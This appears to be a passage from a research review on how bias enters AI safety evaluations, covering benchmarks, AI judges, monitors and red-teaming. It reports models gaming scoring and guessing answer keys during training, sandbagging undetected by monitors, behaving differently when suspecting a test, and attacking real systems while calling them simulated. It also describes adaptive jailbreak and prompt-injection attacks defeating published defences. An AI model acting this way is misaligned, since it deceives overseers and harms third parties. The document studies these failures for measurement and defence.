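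In the 2017 results for blinding, the average ratio was 0.83 for both deaths and subjective outcomes, but Savović and colleagues also estimated how much the bias varied between trials and between meta-analyses. Combining their central estimates gives a 95% range for a single trial's bias of about 0.70 to 0.98 for deaths and 0.47 to 1.47 for subjective outcomes. The estimates of spread are imprecise, but they suggest that lack of blinding can make a treatment look much better or much worse when the outcome is subjective.

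*The unpredictability paradox* describes the same problem for trials without concealed randomisation. Such trials overestimate effects on average, but they can also underestimate, hide or reverse them. So the case for ranking randomised trials above observational studies depends more on how wrong a single observational study might be than on the average error, which is small in these comparisons.

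### Tests for disease as a model for tests of AI

Treatment studies estimate a treatment's effect. Benchmarks, red-teaming and monitoring are usually meant to detect a hazard, which makes them closer to a scan or a blood test. Researchers evaluate a diagnostic test by giving it to a group of people, using a reference standard such as a biopsy to find out who has the disease, and calculating the test's sensitivity and specificity.

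Lijmer and colleagues in 1999, and Rutjes and colleagues in 2006, applied meta-epidemiology to studies of diagnostic tests. They measured, among other things, how much the choice of participants inflates a test's accuracy. Researchers often compare patients known to be very ill with healthy volunteers because it is convenient. This makes the test look more accurate because advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease, and healthy volunteers are less likely to test falsely positive than people with similar symptoms from another illness.

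The usual summary of a diagnostic test's accuracy is the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in a study of very ill patients and healthy volunteers. Its diagnostic odds ratio is 9 × 9 = 81. If both figures are 80% among ordinary patients with suspicious symptoms, the ratio is 4 × 4 = 16. Choosing convenient participants inflated the ratio about fivefold, although sensitivity and specificity each rose by only ten percentage points.

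For the same reason, an AI monitor could seem more accurate than it is. If its developers test it on blatant violations and harmless small talk, they will probably overestimate how well it handles borderline replies in real traffic.

Reviewers of diagnostic studies often use a checklist called QUADAS-2, which covers four places where bias can enter. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* reports how studies of blood clot tests were rated on this checklist and its predecessor. Only 39% of the 308 rated studies had a low risk of bias throughout. The AI examples in the table are possible equivalents.

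| Where bias enters | Example in medicine | Possible equivalent in AI testing | Clot studies with high or unclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of patients | Very ill patients and healthy volunteers | Blatant violations and harmless small talk | 36% |
| Test under study | The person reading a scan knows who is ill | Red-teamers know which model has a planted flaw | 28% |
| Reference standard | The person doing the final diagnosis knows the test result | Human graders see the AI judge's verdict | 35% |
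| Flow and timing | Only some patients get the reference standard | People check only the replies that a monitor flagged | 36% |

The last row can hide a serious failure. If a monitor flags 50 of 100 violations and people check only the flagged replies, they will find only those 50, and the monitor's sensitivity will appear to be 100% instead of 50%.

The comparison with diagnostic testing suits questions about whether something exists or how often it occurs better than questions about effects. For human uplift trials, research on treatment trials is the better guide to bias. The comparison also does not cover evaluation awareness, because a medical condition such as a blood clot does not change in response to being scanned.

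### What made the measurement possible

Medical researchers study the same question many times. The clozapine example used 21 trials of similar comparisons, dated from 1974 to 1997. Few AI models are likely to stay in use long enough for that many teams to test them for the same hazard. Researchers could pool tests of successive models, but then they might mistake a change in the models for a difference between methods.

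Even in medicine, only a small share of the evidence was usable. Savović and colleagues started with 4,371 Cochrane reviews, of which 1,399 had enough information on the risk of bias. These yielded 228 suitable meta-analyses, but only 144 could be used to study blinding, because the others did not include both trials with a low risk of bias from blinding and trials without. Moustgaard and colleagues screened 1,042 reviews, and their largest main analysis included 46 meta-analyses. These searches were feasible because Cochrane keeps its reviews in a common format and, since 2008, has had reviewers rate trials for the same list of flaws.

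Most medical researchers also accepted the well-conducted randomised trial as a comparator. They treated it as closer to the truth for the reasons given earlier, though some philosophers dispute its special status. Without that agreement, the clozapine ratio of 0.66 would show that two groups of trials differed, but not which group was biased. AI testing has no comparator that is as widely accepted across its different questions.

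AI safety evaluation has one practical advantage over medicine, since researchers can repeat a test while changing a single feature. For example, they could save a set of replies and tell a randomly chosen half of the graders which model wrote each one. This would measure the effect of blinding separately from the other flaws that complicate the medical studies. Researchers would still need a reference standard to determine which group's grades were closer to the truth.

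## Static benchmarks

A benchmark's published score depends on which prompts the developers chose, how they ran the model, how they graded its replies and what they called the result. Each choice can push the score up or down.

The effect of a wrong score on a safety assessment depends on what the benchmark measures. A score that is too high makes a model look safer than it is if the benchmark measures refusal of harmful requests, but more dangerous than it is if the benchmark measures the ability to break into computer systems.

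### Choosing the prompts

Most benchmarks use tasks that differ from real use. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a request in plain English. About 41% included constructed tasks, such as questions about a fictional conversation. Only 17% drew any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks, and 12% relied entirely on data that was easy to get.

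The resulting bias can make a model look better or worse than it is. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score would overstate how well a model handles larger numbers. Safety benchmarks often overstate failure instead. On OpenAI's hard harassment prompts, for example, GPT-5.5 failed about three hundred times as often as OpenAI expected it to in ordinary use.

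Choosing prompts that earlier models failed also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail on a different 10% of prompts. A benchmark made only of the older model's failures would give it 0% and the newer model 100%, although the two are equally safe. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes a similar but less extreme design. OpenAI used attacker models to write jailbreaks against its past models, and says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on these prompts are expected. Some of Astra's lead on this test may therefore come from the choice of prompts.

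### Test items in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test items or close copies of them. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely.

Let c be the share of items that leaked and a the share that the model could answer without having seen them. If it gets every leaked item right, then:

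score = c + (1 − c) × a

If a model answers every leaked item correctly, the bias in its score is c × (1 − a), where c is the fraction of items leaked and a is the model's accuracy without leakage. This bias is larger for weaker models. With 20% of items leaked, a model whose accuracy would be 30% scores 44%, while one whose accuracy would be 80% scores 84%. Contamination can therefore shrink the gap between two models even if both saw the same items.

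SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems taken from real bug fixes in public software. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original human fix for some problems. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it does not show how much contamination raised the models' scores, because a model may have memorized the fix for a problem it could have solved without having seen it.

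Developers can check whether exposure to test items during training affected a model's score by writing new items after training and comparing the scores. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to older flaws had affected such results, so it also built a version of the test for June to August 2026. However, a lower score on new items could also mean that they are harder.

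Safety training can also contaminate a refusal test if the developer trains the model on attacks from the same source as the test prompts. For half of the prompts in Astra's static jailbreak tests, OpenAI used an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and computing time to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation lowers the score, and on a test of dangerous capabilities this understates the danger.

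Safeguards can have the same effect. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes outside evaluators' tests of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. When its safeguards flagged a prompt sent through the API, the evaluators got a refusal. When they flagged a prompt in Anthropic's coding tool, an older model answered instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Evaluators had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the product as users would experience it, including refusals and substitute answers.

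One remedy is to report a range. In some capability tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper bound. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25, it can solve between 40% and 65% of them, provided it did not underperform on the tasks it attempted.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured an elicitation shortfall directly. It tested how well models could tell test transcripts from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking every model the same questions, instead of the questions that worked best for each, lowered scores by up to 0.08. The 12 models' scores ranged only from 0.76 to 0.89, so a shortfall of that size could change many of their rankings.

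Scores can also depend on skills that the benchmark is not meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks required a structured output format, which can be difficult for a model to produce. A model may give the right answer but be marked wrong for misplacing a bracket.

### Faulty answer keys and exploitable scoring

OpenAI used to recommend SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. A model must add a feature to existing software with code that passes tests it cannot see. Within eight months, the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

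OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of these tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five software engineers reviewed the flagged tasks separately. The agent review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

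The faults bias scores in both directions. Some tests require details that the instructions don't mention, and some instructions are misleading, so a model can fail even when its code follows the instructions. Other tests check too little and pass incomplete code. The engineers chose inadequate tests of this kind as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the agent review.

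By the engineers' count, a model that solved every sound task would score 65.9%. A score of 80.3% therefore requires passing broken tasks worth at least 14.4 points. Tasks whose tests check too little could account for about 9.4 of those points. The rest must have come from tasks with other faults, where the model may have guessed the missing requirement or remembered the original code.

The audit could have missed broken tasks, because the later reviews covered only what the filter had flagged. An earlier audit had a similar but more one-sided problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports material faults in 59.4% of 138 problems, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. But OpenAI had picked those 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Picking problems this way helps find tests that reject correct code but is likely to miss tests that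 accept bad code, since o3 would appear to have solved those problems.

A model can also deliberately exploit the scoring, which pushes scores up. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that an automatic classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, depending on the stage of training, as ones in which the model recognised a rule and argued its way around it. In 42% of the flagged episodes the model reasoned that the tests would not check what it was doing, and in another 16% it guessed at the answer key. These were training tasks, but benchmarks often use the same kind of automatic scoring.

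### Automatic judges

Most benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review compared at least some answers with a key, and 17% used an AI judge. AI judges are hard to avoid when replies are long and open-ended. Their misses and false alarms bias the measured rate as described earlier, and they can favor one model's writing over another's.

Li and colleagues had six models judge whether transcripts of real coding sessions, written by the same six models, came from a test. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least test-like, and their average rating was 0.155 lower than that of the other models' transcripts on a scale from 0 to 1. All the sessions were real, so which model wrote them should have made no difference, but it explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to writing style. The judges hardly favoured their own families, with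 average ratings of 0.498 for models from the same family and 0.521 for others. Using a judge from another company, a common precaution against favouritism, would therefore have done little to reduce the bias they all shared.

Judges can also be too easily persuaded by a model's reasoning. During a security test, Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems while reasoning that they were simulated. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors, an AI model that looks for dangerous behaviour, on the record of the attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when it saw the actions alone.

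### What the score stands for

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the concept the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, a model that refuses every request would get full marks on a set of harmful prompts. The score would be accurate for those prompts, but calling it a measure of "safety" would greatly overstate the model's judgement. Similarly, a high score on biology questions may not mean the model can help anyone in a laboratory.

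Bean and colleagues found that 78% of benchmarks defined the concept they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as is common for concepts such as harmlessness. Only 53% had evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review stops at 2024 and leaves out companies' internal benchmarks.

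Psychology offers two standard checks: scores on tests of the same concept should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should not track scores on tests of unrelated concepts too closely (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks for 56 AI benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six ways of measuring evaluation awareness in open-weight models and finds a failure of convergent validity, because the results barely correlate. A model could count as highly aware on one measure and not on another.

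### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. According to Li and colleagues, Needham and colleagues were the first to measure this systematically, in 2025. They tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and reported the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents, which use tools and take actions.

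Li and colleagues used 746 newer transcripts and found that the newest model in each company's family scored highest. They treat the result as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly. The question itself may also make the model more likely to label a transcript a test, although the AUROC is unaffected if that raises every transcript's score equally.

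Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and count how often the text mentions being tested. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found such mentions in 41.1% of Astra's samples in its tests for the Astra system card, against 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort the rate was 50.6%, so the measurement depends on how much computing time testers allow.

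This method gives a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add certain labels to code more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65 points more often. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave differently in tests, the result shows that hidden awareness is possible, but not how common it is.

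A third method is to look for patterns in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This method does not depend on the model's output, but it requires access that outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

### Changing a model's awareness

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers alter the model's awareness that it is being tested and observe whether its behaviour changes.

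One technique is steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern in the model's activations. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress several patterns that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one linked to "fake or suspicious content". The model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, as expected if awareness of being tested had been making it look safer. But suppressing suspicion might also make a model worse at noticing harmful requests, so the increase in misbehaviour may not be entirely due to reduced awareness.

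Another technique is to edit the chain of thought and let the model continue. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed. Aranguri and Bloom found that mentions of testing made Kimi K2.5 refuse harmful requests more often, and Schoen and colleagues found that such reasoning reduced covert actions. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found small effects when they inserted and removed mentions of testing in eight open models on four benchmarks. Even replies with and without naturally occurring mentions differed by no more than 3.7 percentage points on average.

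An average across models can hide large individual effects. Most of the effect on safety in that experiment came from one model, Qwen3-32B. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied the same model on 55 harmful prompts that it often described as possible tests. It refused 35% of the time when it did not mention testing, 43% when it described the prompt as a test of its abilities, and 80% when it described the prompt as a test of its safety.

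| What Qwen3-32B mentioned | Replies | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of no stated kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

These differences could partly reflect the prompts, since the most blatantly harmful ones may cause both suspicion and refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore inserted sentences about testing into reasoning that had not mentioned it. Two of these sentences, one about following instructions and one about refusing, produced compliance rates 22 percentage points apart. The paper is inconsistent about which kind of sentence made the model comply more, so the experiment is better evidence that the type of awareness matters than of which type leads to more compliance.

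Steering may also change how accurately graders classify the replies. Zhuang and Aranguri's AI grader matched human labels for the type of awareness in 92% of cases for the unsteered model, but in only 73% for the model steered towards awareness. Some of the apparent difference between the two could therefore be grading error.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, shows why a correlation between suspecting a test and acting safely is hard to interpret. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, and two other open models showed the same pattern. Yet in one episode DeepSeek suspected a test, considered that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, and did the hazardous task anyway because it thought the testers probably wanted it done. The paper concludes that awareness of being tested did not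 systematically influence the outcomes.

### Awareness and sandbagging in recent system cards

In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days.

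In another test, which simulated coding work by OpenAI's staff, Astra produced 53% fewer serious violations than Sol. To check whether test awareness explained the improvement, OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, and the reduction was about 57%. Awareness that the models mentioned therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, although awareness they didn't mention still could.

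Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It makes a capability score too low, and unlike an ordinary elicitation shortfall, it may persist when testers provide better tools or more computing time. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so without its monitors noticing. The finding doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it does make low scores harder to interpret, because a deliberate failure can look the same as an honest one.

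### When belief in a test makes behaviour worse

According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models that detect a test may comply more readily with harmful prompts if there seem to be no real consequences. Most worries about evaluation awareness assume the opposite, that a model behaves better in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that steering this awareness changed behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models.

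Anthropic's September 2026 assessment examines this possibility outside the laboratory, in four incidents where Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation.

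Anthropic replayed parts of three incidents with altered records to see what would make the models stop.

| Model | Change to the record | Replays in which it carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| | Neutral thought inserted | 86% |
| | Thought inserted that the situation was real | 0% |
| | Thought inserted that the internet was simulated | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
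| | Technical signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
| | Direct statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| | Registration record of a real business | 67% |
| | Banner forbidding access | 23% |
| | Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The research model provides the clearest evidence that a model can behave worse because it believes it is in a simulation. Inserting a single thought made it always stop or always continue.

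For Mythos 5 the connection is weaker. Technical signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it said this might be the case from about 11% to 88%, but didn't change how it acted. Only a direct statement stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Its stated belief may also have been partly an excuse. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company and seems to have assumed it had permission, so being forbidden access mattered more than signs of reality.

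Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. That was correct, and a model that attacks systems because it has identified them as fake might leave real ones alone. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed benchmark would give. The UK government's AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with Astra, which attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated exercises. The institute could not yet tell how much Astra's behaviour was influenced by treating the exercises as possible simulations.

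The effect on a benchmark score depends on two rates of bad behaviour. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model believes it is in a test:

measured rate = w × (rate when it believes this) + (1 − w) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose w is 50%, and the model misbehaves in 1% of real cases and in 1% of test runs that it takes to be real. If it misbehaves less when it suspects a test, in 0.2% of runs, the benchmark score will be 0.6%. If it misbehaves more, in 3% of runs, the score will be 2%. Without knowing which applies, researchers cannot correct the score, even if they have measured w perfectly.

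Anthropic's tests before release had missed the problem because they had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty such incidents had created.

### Identical conditions and repeated errors

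Benchmarks have three advantages over other tests: every model faces the same prompts, other researchers can rerun the test to check the result, and the cost is low enough to test many models or every new version of one. Testing every version can help a developer notice a sudden change that a slower method would miss.

Rerunning a benchmark reduces only random error. If the answer key rejects a correct answer, it will do so in every run. OpenAI's 64 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified problem gave a good estimate of how consistently o3 passed the tests, but engineers had to read the problems to find out how many of the tests were wrong.

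Comparing two models removes a bias only if it affects both equally. An error in the answer key may affect both roughly equally, but contamination and evaluation awareness often do not, since a newer model may have seen more of the test items and may recognise tests more often. This is a problem because developers commonly use benchmarks to compare a new model with its predecessor.

Because benchmarks cost little to run, researchers can check them for bias as well as repeat their scores. *ASSERT* (2026) does this for tests of deception and other safety concepts. It first reruns an unchanged test to see how much the result varies by chance. It then changes one choice at a time, such as the AI judge or whether a conversation fails for breaking any criterion or only for breaking most of them. If two judges applying the same rule differ by much more than the reruns do, at least one of them is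 biased.

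## Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers adapt as they go, so nobody can repeat an exercise exactly, as they could with a benchmark. The results also depend on the organisers' decisions. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's decisions about which outside experts to recruit, which version of the model to give them, what instructions to provide and how they should record what they find. Each of these decisions can systematically bias the results, as can later decisions about which attacks count as successes and what to publish.

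### Who takes part

According to *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), testers tend to look for problems they already know about or can easily exploit. The paper describes a Google DeepMind exercise in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model. The researchers sorted a sample of these by topic, together with conversations from two earlier exercises (one by Anthropic, the other at the hacker conference DEF CON) and conversations that ordinary users had flagged for bad model behavior.

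| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Refusals and AI training | 3% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

*Share of each set of conversations, for five of the 20 topics.*

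Advice, recommendations, software and image analysis make up 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but less than 2% of the conversations in each red-teaming exercise. The testers' own interests explain only part of this difference. STAR's instructions also steered people towards bias and medical topics, and users may flag a reply because it is unhelpful rather than harmful.

Background also affects how people approach red-teaming and judge the results. In STAR, graders from the demographic group under attack were more sensitive to harmful replies. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate red-teaming datasets and found that their disciplines shaped whether they saw the work as open exploration or as classification. Testers who sort replies into known categories seem less likely to notice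 a new kind of failure, though interviews cannot measure how many failures each kind of tester would find. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, add that most testing is in English and that most company red-teamers know little about subjects such as law or linguistics. Failures in other languages and in those subjects are therefore easier to miss, which makes a system look safer than it is.

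Some organisers choose red-teamers for their skill. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, in October 2024. The organisers had enrolled 457 US residents in an online exercise and picked the CAMLIS red team from its 30 highest scorers. Selecting for skill is a sensible way to find failures, but it makes the team's success rate a poor guide to what a typical attacker would achieve. The owners of the tested systems had also applied to take part, and companies that expect to do badly may not apply.

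### Access and time

Testing a model before the developer adds safeguards reveals what it can do, but overstates what users could get from the finished product. Testing an early version can also understate the danger if later training makes the model more capable. The released product is the most realistic target, but the public is already using it.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, most of them automated, and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. Suppose that in each hour a tester has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. A half-hour session would find it 1% of the time, two eight-hour days 28% of the time, and two working weeks 80% of the time. A short exercise is therefore biased towards the conclusion that the flaw does not exist.

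### What testers look for

At OpenAI, internal teams generally decide first which areas to test, though outside testers can broaden the list. Kennedy and colleagues cite the criticism that in-house exercises favour developers' categories of harm over those that users might name.

Feffer and colleagues measured how much red-teaming instructions affect the success of attacks. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to name different harms in more or less detail. An AI attacker then used the 45 versions to make 22,500 attacks on five models. On average, changing the type of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, while changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. A low success rate may therefore reflect the instructions almost as much as the model.

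Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%). These comparisons are weaker evidence because the instructions with examples or definitions also differed from the others in other ways. Human testers may also respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that in red-teaming, "coverage is largely a design decision". If the instructions leave out a type of harm, running more attacks under the same instructions is unlikely to reveal it, even though people often value red-teaming for finding the unexpected.

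### Who judges success

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The paper also compared eight automatic graders on the same 1,040 responses from two of Meta's Llama models. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. A human reader put it at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

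Some graders count any reply that is not a refusal, including an obviously joking answer to a request for fake news. Others count only replies that could plausibly cause harm. The choice can reverse a comparison between models. One grader rated Llama 2 more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while a second rated Llama 3 more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The second grader counted 58 successes and a human reader counted 48, but only 13 responses were counted by both. Many of the grader's other 45 were refusals. The human reader was one of the researchers, and someone else might have judged the responses differently.

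In human red-teaming, the person who finds a failure often rates it too. OpenAI asks its outside testers to record a risk level for their findings, and a tester who wants credit has a reason to overstate the risk. STAR reduced this problem by having two other people rate each conversation. If their ratings differed by at least two points on a four-point scale, a third person rated it too.

### What gets published

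Ahmad and colleagues list "select examples" among the things a developer might disclose after a red-teaming exercise. If companies leave out their most embarrassing failures, the public record makes their systems look safer. Academic researchers have the opposite incentive, since a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one.

The report on the CAMLIS exercise was never published. The exercise was part of a NIST testing programme, and testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises reporting by WIRED. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. In a blog post, *unofficial publication*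 (2025), a participant confirms that the report "was never published" and hints at a political motive, but offers no direct evidence of one.

The change of administration may not be the whole explanation, because a former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies was already very difficult under President Biden. NIST does publish some red-teaming work, such as *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* from CAISI, its centre for AI standards. Nobody has a complete list of red-teaming exercises, so it is hard to know how many other reports are unpublished.

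### Failures and success rates

If other people can reproduce a failure, that is strong evidence that the model can fail in that way. For example, red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked to. Different testers, or the same testers with different instructions, might have missed this behavior, but the model would still have been capable of it.

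A red team's success rate is much less useful for estimating how often attacks succeed in real use. Suppose the testers succeed in 40% of their conversations, but only one real conversation in 10,000 is an attack. Even if every real attacker were as skilled as the testers, successful attacks would make up only 0.004% of real conversations. Red-teaming can estimate the success rate, but the share of real conversations that are attacks has to come from another source.

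Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing success rates is a meaningful way to decide which of two systems is safer if the comparison meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Comparing three-year survival on one medical treatment with two-year survival on another would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate. To check either condition, readers need to know what counted as success, which harmful goals the testers pursued, and what limits they worked under, including the number of attempts.

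Differences in the number of attempts often break the first condition. A published comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods used 160 harmful requests. Against a Llama 2 model, 31% of the requests succeeded on a single attempt without any jailbreak, while the best jailbreak scored 88% with about 50 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the requests without a jailbreak, allowing 50 attempts at each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the extra attempts alone may explain much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage.

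The same 160 requests also show how a rate can fail the validity condition. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which is hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly did not break it. Yet this category had the highest success rate for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, which made the models look less safe than they were.

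A fairer comparison would randomly assign equally skilled testers to the two systems, give them the same goals and time, and hide from the graders which system produced each reply. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers like those testers.

### Fixed, adaptive and human attacks

Red-teaming results can change greatly with how hard the attackers try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI system reads). The defences' developers had typically tested them with fixed sets of attacks, or with weak automated attacks that were not designed for the specific defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. The paper's adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the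 12. For one defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. In every scenario that participants attacked, at least one of them succeeded, whereas the fixed attack succeeded in none. An automated adaptive search was run on 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. One succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

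Comparing the 100% for people with the 69% for the search is unfair, because many people attacked each scenario independently, while the search ran only once, with up to 800 queries. The human lead may also have shrunk since 2025. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, a frontier model was a stronger attacker than a smaller one, so automated attacks probably improve as models do.

The success rate per submission was much lower than the 100%. Against one defence, it ranged from 0% to 2.4%, depending on the model. It was an unreliable measure of whether a defence worked. For five of six models, the rate was higher with one filter in place than without it, in one case 23.8% compared with 9.3%. The filter probably did not make those models easier to attack. The people who attacked the two versions may have differed in skill, or some may have submitted many more attempts than others.

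### What a clean result is worth

If testers find no failures, the system may be safe or the testers may have missed something. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a formula for the strength of this evidence. Let q1 be the probability that one trial elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q0 the probability that it elicits harm from a model with acceptable risk, which may still fail occasionally. If n independent trials find nothing, then:

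evidence of safety, in bits = n × |log2[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]|

Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. For one red-teaming campaign with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, a clean result is one ninth as likely (0.1 / 0.9) from an unsafe model as from an acceptable one, which amounts to 3.17 bits. The last column of the table shows how each result would change a 50% prior probability that the model is unsafe.

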